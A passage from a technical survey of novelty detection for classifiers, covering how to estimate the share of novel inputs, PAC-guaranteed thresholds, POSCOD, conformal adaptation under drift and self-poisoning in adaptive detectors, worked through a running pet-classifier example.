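The true novel share on CIFAR-10 was 22%, so an underestimate could be off by at most 22 points. The average error of 33.1 points must therefore come largely from overestimates, which unrecognized drift would produce. The discriminator also uses an older estimation formula, so drift may not explain the whole gap. Separate estimates fail badly on CIFAR-100, Newsgroups-20 and DermNet, which have many classes. PULSE has the lowest error on every dataset except CIFAR-100, where the discriminator does better despite its wrong assumption.

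Garg and colleagues' error bound for PULSE also depends on the number of classes. It grows roughly with the square root of k³/n, where k is now the number of known classes and n is the number of labelled inputs. Ten times as many classes would require about a thousand times as many labelled inputs to keep the same bound, although the actual error may be much smaller.

Later work builds on the same idea. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) estimates the proportions of all classes, including the novel one, in a single statistical model. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) discusses the upward bias in estimates of a known class's share. It also discusses a correction by du Plessis and colleagues, which changes how the method measures the fit between the known inputs and the stream.

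### Drift in how known inputs look

Correcting the class proportions does not help if the images within each class change. A new camera can make clear portraits of both dogs and cats unclear, and both separate estimates then come out too low. If the fraction of clear portraits falls from 80% to 70% in each class and the true novel share is zero, PULSE also returns a novel share of at least 12.5%, because only 70% of the stream falls in the clear regions.

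Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, proved that this limit applies to all methods. Strong positivity is not enough once the known inputs can change in more general ways than label shift. For any algorithm, there are distributions that satisfy strong positivity and that some rule could classify without error, but on which the algorithm is wrong at least half the time on average.

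They replace strong positivity with two other assumptions. A rule must exist that perfectly separates the novel class from the known ones, and known inputs seen in deployment must fall within the range that the training distribution can produce. Any known input in that range may then become more or less common. In their experiments on images and text, existing methods performed substantially worse under drift, and methods based on a discriminator did worst when the novel class was rare. Their method, CoLOR, performed better in both conditions.

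The first assumption is demanding for the pet classifier, because some known photographs fall in every group, including D. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the novel photographs are X-rays, only the X-rays lie outside the range of known photographs. An operator who allows for any drift within that range can be sure only that the X-rays are novel. If the true share of novel photographs is 30%, the X-rays make up 6% of the stream, so the operator can conclude only that at least 6% is novel.

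## Turning an estimated share into a threshold

An operator who has estimated the novel share can calculate the novel acceptance rate without labelled novel inputs. A rule that accepts only group A accepts 70% of known photographs and 50.5% of the deployment batch described earlier. If 30% of the batch is novel, known photographs account for 0.7 × 70% = 49 percentage points of the 50.5. The other 1.5 points must be novel photographs, so the rule accepts 1.5 / 30 = 5% of novel photographs.

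With u for the fraction of the stream that the system accepts, the calculation is

a_N = (u − (1−π)·a_K) / π

The formula works for any score and any threshold. For the rule that accepts A and C, u is 65.1% and a_K is 78%, which gives (0.651 − 0.546)/0.3 = 35%.

The failure rate follows in the same way, because every accepted input is a failure unless it is a known input with a right answer. If c is the fraction of known inputs that the system accepts and answers correctly, then

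failure rate = 1 − (1−π)·c/u

For A and C, c is 76.2%, and the failure rate at a 30% share is 18.1%, as calculated earlier from the true novel acceptance rate.

Dividing by π magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 known photographs and 1,000 from the stream, the estimated novel acceptance rate for group A has a standard error of 6 percentage points at a 30% share, 20 points at 10% and 205 points at 1%, which makes the estimate uninformative at a 1% share.

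### A guarantee on catching novel inputs

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses this subtraction to choose a threshold. Its example is a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples, where some specimens belong to species absent from its training data. The goal is to raise an alarm for, say, 95% of those specimens with as few false alarms as possible, because a scientist has to examine each one.

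The operator needs a sample of known inputs, an unlabelled sample of the stream, a score and the novel share π. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the scores of all inputs in both samples.
2. For each possible threshold, find the fraction of each sample that scores at or below it.
3. Subtract, as above, to estimate the fraction of novel inputs at or below each threshold.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which this estimate is at most q, the novel acceptance rate the operator is aiming for.

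The guarantee is of the type called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the samples, the system catches at least a fraction 1−q−ε of novel inputs, provided that each sample contains more than

½ · ln(2/(1−√(1−δ))) · (1/ε²) · ((2−π)/π)²

inputs. The last factor comes from the subtraction. The step divides the error in the stream sample by π and the error in the known sample by π/(1−π), and the two multipliers add up to (2−π)/π. A standard inequality by Massart limits how far a sample's score distribution can be from the true one at any threshold, and it supplies the rest of the formula.

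For 95% confidence and a margin ε of 5 percentage points, the formula gives these sizes.

| Novel share | Inputs needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 30% | 28,100 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million |

The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the threshold then rejects a large part of the known inputs. It also holds on a stream with a different share of novel inputs, as long as the novel inputs are of the same kind. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out adversarial settings, where someone chooses the novel inputs to get past the system.

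A longer version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), explains how to choose q. An operator who can tolerate missing 10% of novel inputs should find the smallest ε that the sample size allows, then set q to 10% minus ε. With a 30% share of novel inputs, 95% confidence and 100,000 inputs in each sample, the smallest ε is 2.6 points, so q is 7.4%. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, ε is 8.4 points and q is 1.6%, which lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.

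### How the algorithm did in experiments

In the 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial data with nine measurements per input. Novel inputs had unusually high values on three or four of the nine, chosen at random. The score came from an isolation forest trained on the known sample. The table shows averages over 100 runs with a target of catching 98% of novel inputs.

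| Novel share | Novel inputs caught, 1,000 in each sample | Novel inputs caught, 10,000 in each sample | Known inputs rejected, 10,000 in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 5.1% |

The ideal threshold for this score would have rejected 3.7% of known inputs. The algorithm came close to its target with far smaller samples than the theorem requires. At a 10% share of novel inputs, 95 of the 100 runs reached the detection rate with 1,000 inputs in each sample, while the theorem would have required about 196,000 to guarantee that rate. An operator could reasonably use smaller samples than those in the table of sizes, but would then rely on experience with similar data instead of a proof.

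Sampling noise can make the estimated novel acceptance rate negative or make it fall as the threshold rises, neither of which can happen with a real acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues kept the raw estimates after trying to replace them with the closest curve that goes from 0 to 1 and never falls. At a 10% novel share with 1,000 inputs in each sample, the replacement raised the detection rate from 96.0% to 98.2%, but it also raised the rejection rate for known inputs from 6% to 42%.

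On six standard datasets, with a target detection rate of 95%, the system rejected between 3.6% and 26.9% of known inputs, depending on the dataset and the share of novel inputs. The detection rate was very close to 95% on the three datasets with the most data, which include Shuttle and Covertype. It was also close to 95% on two image collections, but the system rejected more known images there, especially handwritten digits.

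### The guarantee needs an upper bound on the share

All these experiments used the true share. An operator who assumes a share π′ gets a different answer, and rewriting the subtraction shows in which direction it moves:

estimated a_N = a_K − (a_K − u)/π′

The system normally accepts a larger fraction of known inputs than of the whole stream, so a_K − u is positive and the estimate rises with π′. The next table applies the formula to the pet classifier when the true share is 30%.

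| Assumed share | Estimated novel acceptance, accept only A | Estimated novel acceptance, accept A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −27.5% | 13.5% |
| 27.9% | 0% | 31.7% |
| 30% (true) | 5.0% | 35.0% |
| 40% | 21.3% | 45.8% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 65.1% |

An assumed share of 40% is cautious, because it leads the operator to overestimate how many novel photographs the rule lets in. Assuming 20% gives a negative estimate for group A, which the algorithm treats as safe because it accepts any threshold whose estimate is at most q.

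Liu and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds if the operator uses an upper bound on the share, provided the score is admissible. A score is admissible if, at every threshold, the system accepts at least as large a fraction of known inputs as of the stream. If novel inputs tended to score lower than known ones, the estimate would fall as π′ rises, and an upper bound would no longer be cautious.

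The share estimators from the previous section are the wrong kind to use here because they give a lower bound. The 27.9% estimate is the share at which group A would contain no novel photographs, so using it in the subtraction always gives a novel acceptance rate of zero for A. With near novelty (the foxes and wolves), the estimate is 12.9% for a true share of 30%. The subtraction again gives zero for A, although accepting A lets in 40% of the foxes and wolves. An operator who wanted to accept at most 5% of novel photographs would wrongly conclude that accepting A was safe.

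Liu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they had not found a method that guarantees an upper bound. That fits the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no useful upper bound holds for all distributions. For operators who have no upper bound, the 2022 paper tests nine estimators of the share and reports that several give reasonable estimates and usable detection results. These findings are experimental, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

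An upper bound can also come from domain knowledge, earlier data, or inspecting a sample of the stream. Inspection requires labeling each sampled input, but only as "known" or "novel". If 30 of 100 sampled deployment photographs are novel, a 95% upper limit on the share is about 38%. If none are novel, the limit is about 3%.

Even a slightly high upper bound can cause many more known inputs to be rejected. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues overstated the share by up to one percentage point, with true shares of 10%, 20% and 40%. The detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points, while the fraction of known inputs rejected rose by 1 to 33.6 points.

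The formula explains how one point can do so much. Suppose the score is perfect, so that the system can accept every known input without accepting a novel one. The true share is 10%, the operator assumes 11%, and q is 5%. For a threshold that accepts no novel inputs, the estimate is

(0.90·a_K − 0.89·a_K) / 0.11 = 0.091·a_K

To keep this at or below 5%, the system can accept at most 55% of known inputs. It rejects the rest because the operator has mistaken a few known inputs for novel ones, and a few are a large fraction of such a small group. If the true share of novel inputs were 40%, overstating it by one point would do no harm with the same score. The ratio of the estimated share to the true share matters more than the difference between them.

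### Correcting the novelty ratio with inputs that are certainly known

Liu and colleagues take the score as given. Two algorithms for combined rules use the estimated share earlier, to build the novelty ratio g. Both start by training a classifier to tell known inputs from the stream. Its output provides the ratio m(x), the probability of x in the stream divided by its probability among known inputs. This ratio mixes novel and known inputs, since

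m(x) = (1−π) + π·g(x)

so the operator has to subtract 1−π and divide by π to get g.

Narasimhan and colleagues estimate 1−π from a set of strictly known inputs, which are inputs that could not be novel. For these g is 0, so m is exactly 1−π. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Train a network on labelled known inputs and the unlabelled "wild" sample, so that it both classifies known inputs and separates them from the wild sample.
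2. Compute m for the strictly known inputs and take the average as the estimate of 1−π.
3. Subtract this estimate from m for every input and divide by the estimated π to get g.
4. Put r and g into the combined rule with the chosen penalties.

No group in the pet example is free of novel photographs, but group A nearly is. If the operator uses clear portraits as the strictly known set, the estimate of 1−π is 0.505/0.7 = 0.721, close to the true value of 0.7, so the resulting novelty ratios are nearly right.

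| Group | Ratio m | True g | g from clear portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.071 | 0 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| C | 1.83 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| D | 8.20 | 25 | 26.8 |

Narasimhan and colleagues say that the operator can either pick out prototypical training inputs, like these portraits, or take a random subset of the known inputs. They use a random subset in their experiments, 5% of the known test images. That choice matters a great deal when novel inputs resemble known ones. Averaged over all known photographs, m is

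0.70 × 0.721 + 0.20 × 0.925 + 0.08 × 1.825 + 0.02 × 8.2 = 1

and this is no accident. Weighting each group's ratio by its share of known inputs just adds up the stream, which always comes to 1. A random subset therefore gives an estimated novel share of zero, whatever the true share, and the next step divides by zero. The average equals 1−π only if novel inputs never look like known ones.

For the house numbers and textures in their tests, that may be nearly true. A learned ratio is also imperfect. If it is too low for the strangest known inputs, the average falls below 1 by an amount that has little to do with the share of novel inputs. Picking prototypical inputs is the safer option.

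Their results don't show how accurate the estimated share was, because resetting the threshold for each rejection rate hides most errors in it. A comparison with a rival method, DCE, is more informative about the rule as a whole. DCE learns a rejection score from the same two samples but compares it directly with the class scores, without correcting for known inputs in the wild sample. When the wild sample contained 10% novel images of the same kind as those in the test, Algorithm 1 had the lower failure measure on all seven datasets, by between 0.014 and 0.022. This modest gain reflects both the correction and a different rejection rule.

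### POSCOD's corrected curve

POSCOD, by Franc and colleagues, estimates the share of novel inputs from the shape of the curve that separates known inputs from the stream. It does not need a strictly known set.

An ordinary two-way classifier uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. Here, the probability that an input came from the known sample has a maximum below 1, because the stream contains known inputs too, but a sigmoid would let the classifier exceed that maximum. If the two samples are the same size and 30% of the stream is novel, the stream sample has 0.7 known inputs for every one in the known sample. An input that is certainly known therefore has only a 1/1.7, or 58.8%, chance of having come from the known sample.

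The corrected sigmoid has this ceiling built in:

P(x came from the known sample) = 1 / (1 + a + exp(z(x)))

where z(x) is a learned score and a is an extra number that training fits along with z. The ceiling is 1/(1+a). With n_K inputs in the known sample and n_U in the stream sample, the share follows from

π = 1 − a·n_K/n_U

In the pet example, a photograph in group A has a 58.1% chance of having come from the known sample, just below the ceiling. If training took 58.1% as the ceiling, a would be 0.721 and the estimated share 27.9%, the same as from the region bound. The corrected curve can improve on this estimate by extrapolating, if its shape is right. Franc and colleagues prove that the shape is exactly right when the network's internal features follow bell curves with the same spread for known and novel inputs. Otherwise, they advise checking the fit on each dataset.

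The rest of the method follows the rule given earlier for the SCOD problem. It weights g(x) by α·t/(1−α), where α is again the relative penalty for accepting novel inputs, and sets the threshold to accept a fraction t of the known inputs.

POSCOD estimates the share of novel inputs in the recorded sample and uses it only to put g on the right scale. It doesn't need the share at test time, because the best rule for the SCOD problem is the same at every share. An operator could therefore collect the sample in a week with many novel inputs and use the rule in a week with fewer, if the kind of novelty stayed the same.

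### Results with a half-novel sample

Franc and colleagues compared the corrected curve with a standard sigmoid in the ImageNet test described earlier, where half of the recorded sample was novel. They also tried combining r and g with either the weighted sum or SIRC, an earlier formula by Xia and Bouganis that multiplies its two terms. The figures are again the averaged SCOD objective in percent, with α = 0.5, and lower is better.

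| Novel images | Weighted sum, corrected curve | Weighted sum, standard curve | SIRC, corrected curve | SIRC, standard curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 6.37 | 7.28 | 14.27 | 11.27 |
| NINCO (near) | 7.44 | 8.83 | 12.67 | 9.28 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 4.16 | 5.15 | 8.02 | 4.34 |
| Textures | 4.38 | 5.33 | 10.50 | 5.94 |
| OpenImage-O (mixed photographs) | 6.48 | 7.22 | 9.75 | 7.22 |

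NINCO is a small, hand-checked collection chosen to be hard. For example, a marbled newt is novel while a common newt is known.

The corrected curve improved the weighted sum on every dataset. SIRC did better with the standard curve, so the fairest comparison on SSB-Hard compares 6.37 with 11.27, not with 14.27. On iNaturalist the two methods performed almost equally well.

The advantage also depends on α. At α = 0.1, where accepting novel inputs has little weight, SIRC with the corrected curve scored 8.43 on SSB-Hard and the weighted sum scored 8.44. On NINCO, SIRC did slightly better.

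### Smaller shares in the recorded sample

An operator usually can't count on a sample that is half novel. In an appendix, Franc and colleagues repeat the test with smaller shares of novel inputs in the recorded sample, keeping the test set half novel. The last column below gives results for the best combination of the top softmax probability and an existing novelty score. They selected and tuned that combination on the test data.

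| Novel images | 10% novel | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Best existing combination, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 17.20 | 13.91 | 10.94 | 9.67 | 6.37 | 16.01 |
| NINCO | 12.41 | 12.68 | 10.11 | 10.27 | 7.44 | 11.75 |
| iNaturalist | 4.54 | 4.36 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.16 | 5.53 |
| Textures | 5.52 | 4.98 | 4.83 | 4.60 | 4.38 | 5.91 |
| OpenImage-O | 9.11 | 7.68 | 7.67 | 7.17 | 6.48 | 7.41 |

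The appendix's figures for 50% are slightly lower (5.88 on SSB-Hard, for example). They match the results the paper lists elsewhere for weights tuned on test data, so the table uses the untuned figures from the main experiment.

With far novelty, such as plants and textures, a sample with 10% novel images is almost as good as one with 50%. With near novelty, most of the benefit disappears. At a 10% share, POSCOD does worse than the tuned existing scores on SSB-Hard, NINCO and OpenImage-O, although the comparison favours the existing scores because an operator could not tune them this way. Franc and colleagues expect the method to fail when the share is close to zero. None of these tests goes below 10%, so they give little evidence that the method would work for an operator who expects 1%.

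### What a wrong share does to POSCOD

An error in the estimated share affects POSCOD differently from the algorithm of Liu and colleagues. In POSCOD, g is (m − (1−π))/π. The subtracted part is the same for all inputs, so the error changes the ranking only through the division. If the operator's estimate is π′, the weight on novelty is wrong by a factor of π/π′. An estimate of 12.9% for a true 30% makes the weight 2.3 times too large. An understated share therefore gives novelty too much weight in POSCOD, whereas it makes Liu and colleagues' threshold too lax. POSCOD's acceptance rate for known inputs stays on target despite the error, because the operator sets the threshold on known inputs.

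With near novelty, t = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the pet classifier accepts A and half of B under either weight, so the inflated weight does not change the objective. At α = 0.2, the correct weight ranks C ahead of B. The inflated weight reverses that order, which raises the objective from 0.150 to 0.154.

The formula can work less well on real data. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as near novelty, POSCOD scored 8.93 with the weight from the formula and 5.07 with a weight tuned on the test data, where lower is better. A simple score based on the distance to the nearest training images reached 5.41, so POSCOD was slightly better than this score with the tuned weight but clearly worse with the formula's. When Franc and colleagues learned g from images labelled as novel, the gap between the formula and tuning was much smaller, 3.66 against 3.02. The scale of g was evidently wrong in the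 first case. The error could come from either the estimated share or the learned ratio, and the scores don't show which.

### What a wrong share costs

For an operator who pays for each mistake, the share matters in yet another way. The cost-based rule uses the odds that x is novel, and these follow from the ratio m:

odds = m(x)/(1−π) − 1

This formula does not divide by π, so small shares cause no special trouble. An operator who assumes a share of π′ when the true share is π gets 1 + odds wrong by a factor of (1−π)/(1−π′). Assuming 5% when the true share is 10% makes 1 + odds about 5% too low, whereas the same mistake would double POSCOD's weight.

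With near novelty and a true share of 30%, group A makes up 61% of the stream, so m is 0.61/0.7 = 0.871. The true odds of novelty in group A are 0.245, slightly above the limit of 0.23 for accepting it, so the best choice is to reject everything, with a loss of 0.175 per photograph. With the estimate of 12.9%, the estimated odds for A are zero, so the operator accepts A and the loss is 0.182.

A share that is wrong by more than half therefore costs 0.007 per photograph. The loss is small because 30% is only just above the 28.7% at which group A stops being worth answering. For one group, the cost of a wrong decision equals the distance between the true share and the group's switch point, multiplied by

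k·(ε1−r) + n·(ε2−ε3)

where k and n are the fractions of known and novel inputs in the group. For group A this is 0.7 × 0.23 + 0.4 = 0.561, and 0.561 × 1.3% gives the 0.007.

The loss becomes large when the share is far beyond the switch point or when the penalty for answering a novel input is high. If 60% of the stream were foxes and wolves, the estimate would be 25.7% and the operator would still accept A, incurring a penalty of 0.276 instead of 0.100. If answering a novel input carries a penalty of 10 and the share is 30%, accepting A incurs 1.26 per photograph, seven times as much as rejecting everything. The operator would get no warning from raising the penalty, because the estimate puts no novel photographs in A.

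Overstating the share of novel inputs usually does less harm than understating it. In the earlier example of seasonal drift, no photographs were novel but the estimator returned 14.3%. The operator would stop answering group C, and the loss would rise from 0.094 to 0.112. Overstating the share adds at most the loss from one referral for each known input rejected needlessly, while the harm from understating it grows with the loss assigned to a missed novel input.

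The operator can also badly misjudge the failure rate when the decision is nearly right. In the example with a cost of 0.182, the failure-rate formula with a share of 12.9% gives 2.0%, which is just the error rate on known photographs in A. The true failure rate is 21.3%. An operator who had promised at most 5% would believe that the system was meeting that limit.

The operator can compute the best rule at both ends of the plausible range, using the estimate from unlabelled data as the lower end and the upper limit from a small inspected sample as the upper end. Suppose the operator has inspected 100 photographs and found 30 novel ones, which puts the upper end at 38%. With the original mix of novelty, the lower end is 27.9%, and accepting only A is the best rule at both ends, so more labels would not change the decision. With near novelty, the lower end is 12.9%. The best rule is then to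 accept A at the lower end and reject everything at the upper end, so inspecting more photographs would be worthwhile.

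## When the share changes during deployment

A threshold based on an estimated share suits the period when the operator recorded the sample. If the novel share then rises from 1% to 10% and the pet classifier still accepts groups A and C, the cost per 1,000 photographs is 15.6 higher than if it accepted only A. The operator needs new information from the stream to keep the threshold up to date.

### Tracking the share with a sliding window

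A sliding window contains the most recent W inputs. Suppose the pet classifier accepts only group A. It rejects 30% of known photographs and 95% of novel ones, so its rejection rate is 30% + 65% × π, where π is the novel share. When π rises from 1% to 10%, the rejection rate rises from 30.7% to 36.5%. In a window of 1,000 photographs, that is a rise of about 4 standard errors, which is easy to detect. In a window of 200, it is only 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone produces a rise at least that large in about 4% of windows.

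The operator can also count the photographs in a single group. The table gives the rise in standard errors when the share goes from 1% to 10%.

| What the operator counts | Kind of novelty | Rate at 1% | Rate at 10% | Rise, window of 1,000 | Rise, window of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside group A | Original mix | 30.7% | 36.5% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Group D | Original mix | 2.5% | 6.8% | 8.8 | 3.9 |
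| Everything outside group A | Near | 30.3% | 33.0% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Group D | Near | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Group D gives the clearer signal with the original mix because few known photographs fall there. Neither count shows the change reliably with foxes and wolves, even in the larger window.

A longer window reduces the noise but delays the response. Suppose the operator raises an alarm when the rejection rate in a window of 1,000 photographs is three standard errors above its usual level. After the share jumps to 10%, the window fills with the new mixture, and the average rate reaches the alarm line after about 750 photographs. Lowering the alarm line to two standard errors shortens the delay to about 500 photographs, but about 2% of windows would raise a false alarm when the share has not changed.

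If the share rises gradually, by one percentage point per 1,000 photographs, the average over the last 1,000 photographs is half a point behind the current share and has a standard error of 2.2 points. The average over the last 5,000 is 2.5 points behind, with a standard error of 1.0. The combined error is smallest with a window of about 2,200. If the share rises at a tenth of that speed, the best window is about 10,000.

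Noise in the estimate matters less than it may seem. Near the 5.1% switch point, an error of 2.2 points adds at most 7 per 1,000 photographs to the loss of the pet classifier's operator. But here too, drift in the known inputs can look like a change in the share.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

An operator who learns whether each answer was right can adjust the threshold without estimating the share. The standard method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed for prediction sets. A prediction set is a range or list of possible outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, say 90%. The permitted miss rate α is then 10%, and the method works with an adjustable level α_t that starts at α:

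1. Form the prediction set at level α_t. A lower level gives a larger set.
2. Observe the true outcome. Set err to 1 if the set missed it and to 0 otherwise.
3. Update the level: α_{t+1} = α_t + γ·(α − err).

The step size γ controls how fast the level moves. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, so a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. These movements cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss.

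The level can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains every outcome, so the next update raises the level again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and the next update lowers it. Adding up all T updates therefore limits how far the average miss rate can be from α:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT)

At the settings above, the limit is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 outcomes. It holds for any sequence of data, including one chosen to defeat the method. A larger γ tightens the limit and speeds up adaptation, but makes the level fluctuate more.

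Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility with a 90% target. Over two-year periods, its hit rate stayed as close to 90% as random variation allowed. A fixed level missed far too often for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the method's guarantee is weaker than the usual conformal one because it covers only the average over the stream, so a method could meet it by never missing for nine weeks and always missing in the tenth.

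The same update can control a classifier that may decline. Let q be the fraction of held-out known inputs that the current threshold accepts, capped at 1, and let err be 1 when the system accepts an input and fails on it, whether the input is novel or misclassified. The update is q + γ·(α − err). When q is below 0, the system rejects everything and cannot fail, so the same argument shows that accepted failures make up at most

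α + (q₁ + γ)/(γT)

of the stream on average, where q₁ is the starting value. The bound contains neither π nor g. Conformal calibration on known inputs cannot provide such a bound.

Suppose the pet classifier's operator allows accepted failures to make up 3% of the stream and uses a weight of 0.02, which ranks the groups A, C, B, D. At a 1% novel share, the system settles near accepting A, C and 14% of B. At a 10% share, it settles near accepting A and 37% of C. The rise in the novel share therefore lowers q from 0.81 to 0.73. Each excess failure lowers q by 0.005, so the change takes about 16 excess failures. With γ = 0.05 it would take fewer than two, but every failure would then lower q by almost 0.05. The update also controls the failure rate instead of minimizing cost, so at a 1% share the system accepts some of group B even though referring those inputs would cost less.

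The difficulty is that err requires checking every accepted answer. Most online conformal methods assume that the true label arrives at every step, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026). Several recent methods need less:

- Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, assume that the operator sees the label only if the prediction set contains it. For example, a user can confirm the right document only if the search returned it.
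- *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) handles labels that a human teacher gives a robot only occasionally.
- *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats systems that may answer "I don't know" and receive only partial feedback.
- *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) presents a method that needs the label only with a fixed probability at each step.

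People usually label the inputs that a classifier rejects, so labels are missing for the inputs it answers. This is the opposite of the feedback that Ge and colleagues assume.

### Adapting without any labels

Many recent methods adapt to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (2026) reports that a fixed threshold generalizes poorly across different sets of known images. It instead sets the threshold using two groups of test inputs, those presumed known and those presumed novel. *Your Data Is Not Perfect* (2024) computes a separate threshold for each input from the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. Both methods rely on the system's own guesses about which inputs are novel, and errors in these guesses can reinforce themselves.

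Some detectors keep a dictionary of the inputs that looked most novel and give higher novelty scores to inputs that resemble its entries. They add a fixed fraction of every batch to the dictionary. If novel inputs arrive in bursts, many batches contain none, so the detector adds known inputs instead. Similar known inputs then look more novel, and the detector adds more of them. Balachandran (2026) studied this failure in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a single-author preprint covering 96 combinations of models and datasets for images, text and documents.

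Balachandran measured this effect over 4.3 million additions. If a fraction ρ of the dictionary consists of known inputs added by mistake, about 0.05 + 0.945ρ of the next additions are also known inputs. When ρ is one half, that is 52%, so the errors accumulate until known inputs make up over 90% of the dictionary. When novel inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the total, the detectors' ability to separate known from novel inputs fell by 0.163 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It fell by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. At a 1% share with bursts, the adaptive detector did worse than its frozen version in all 96 combinations.

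Balachandran's remedy compares each candidate for the dictionary with a fixed sample of known inputs, not with the dictionary, so earlier mistakes cannot cause new ones. In the standard tests, known inputs never made up more than 11.1% of the dictionary. But the cleaner dictionary did not improve detection. A frozen detector would have separated known from novel inputs equally well, which suggests that operators should adapt the threshold before they adapt the score.

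A fixed threshold has its own problem, because known inputs drift. In the same experiments, thresholds set to reject 10% of known training inputs rejected 19.4% of known test inputs. Balachandran proposes resetting the threshold from the unlabelled stream. If the system rejects a fraction u of the stream, it rejects at most u/(1−π) of the known inputs, even if everything it rejects is known. The method therefore works in three steps:

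1. Compute conformal p-values for the inputs in a recent window and estimate the novel share with Storey's formula.
2. Add a margin for sampling error to get an upper estimate π′.
3. Set the threshold to reject slightly less than a fraction α·(1−π′) of the window.

For α = 10% and π′ = 20%, the system rejects at most 8% of the stream. If 10% of the pet photographs are novel and the weight is 0.2, it rejects all of group D and 12% of group C, which amounts to 2.9% of known photographs and 54% of novel ones. An operator who could identify the known photographs would reject all of C and D, which is exactly 10% of known photographs and 80% of novel ones.

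The measured results show a similar loss in detection. In 1,695 tests with substantial drift, the method always rejected fewer than 10% of known inputs, and 4.2% on average. It caught a median of 67% of the novel inputs that an ideal threshold would have caught.

Drift usually raises the estimated share, as in the seasonal example of the pet classifier, and this error is safe here because it lowers the quota. Novel inputs that look ordinary lower the estimate and so raise the quota. For example, if the true share is 30% but near novelty reduces the estimate to 12.9%, the system could reject up to 12.4% of known photographs instead of 10%. The operator cannot check for this without labels, but can replace the estimate with a maximum share chosen in advance.

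Balachandran also proved that some loss of detection is unavoidable. Suppose a threshold used to reject 10% of known inputs and now rejects 14.5% of the stream. Either the known inputs have drifted, or 5% of the stream is novel and looks just like the known inputs that the threshold rejects. The system can't tell these cases apart without labels. To keep known rejections at 10% in the first case, it must accept almost a third of the inputs that the old threshold rejects, so in the second case it catches at most 10/14.5 = 69% of the novel inputs. If 10% of the stream is novel, it catches at most 53% of them.

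### Inputs chosen to move the threshold

If a model updates itself on the inputs it receives in use, anyone who can send it inputs can affect what it learns. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies attackers who do this to degrade the model's results for other users.

An attacker can easily distort the pet classifier's sliding-window estimate. Suppose 10% of 1,000 photographs are novel and someone adds 1,000 clear portraits of common breeds. The fraction of photographs outside group A halves from 36.5% to 18.3%, so the estimated share of novel photographs drops to zero and the operator starts accepting group C. The make-up of group C has not changed, so rejecting it is still the better choice. The operator can detect this attack, because even a stream with no novel photographs should have 30% outside group A. The operator could not detect it this way if the added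 photographs matched the usual mix of known ones.

A threshold that rejects a fixed fraction of the stream has the opposite weakness. If the system rejects the strangest 8% of images and an attacker sends enough bizarre ones to fill that quota, every other novel image is accepted.

In Balachandran's tests, an attacker who imitated unusual known inputs could not corrupt the protected dictionary or raise the rate at which known inputs were rejected, but did reduce the number of novel inputs caught. The tests covered only one attack, which was not optimized against the defence, so stronger attacks may do more damage.

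### Labels from the people who handle rejections

When the system rejects an input, a person examines it and usually identifies it. These labels take no extra work, but they come only from rejected inputs. Suppose 10% of 1,000 pet photographs are novel and the system accepts groups A and C. Reviewers see the 65 novel photographs in groups B and D. Someone using only these labels would conclude that the system rejects every novel photograph, but it accepts 35% of them.

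*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) corrects the bias by also checking each accepted input with a small probability p. Each novel input found in a check counts 1/p times, to represent those that nobody checked. With p = 0.2, reviewers check about 147 of the 737 accepted photographs and find about 7 novel ones, which count as 35. The estimated novel acceptance rate is 35/(65 + 35) = 35%, which is correct. The divisor needs the same weighting. The 2024 paper defines it as the number of novel inputs that people have identified, which would be 72 here and give 49%. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the weighted total.

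The checks increase the reviewers' workload from 263 photographs to about 410. Checking only 5% of accepted photographs would add 37, but would have a 17% chance of missing all 35 novel ones.

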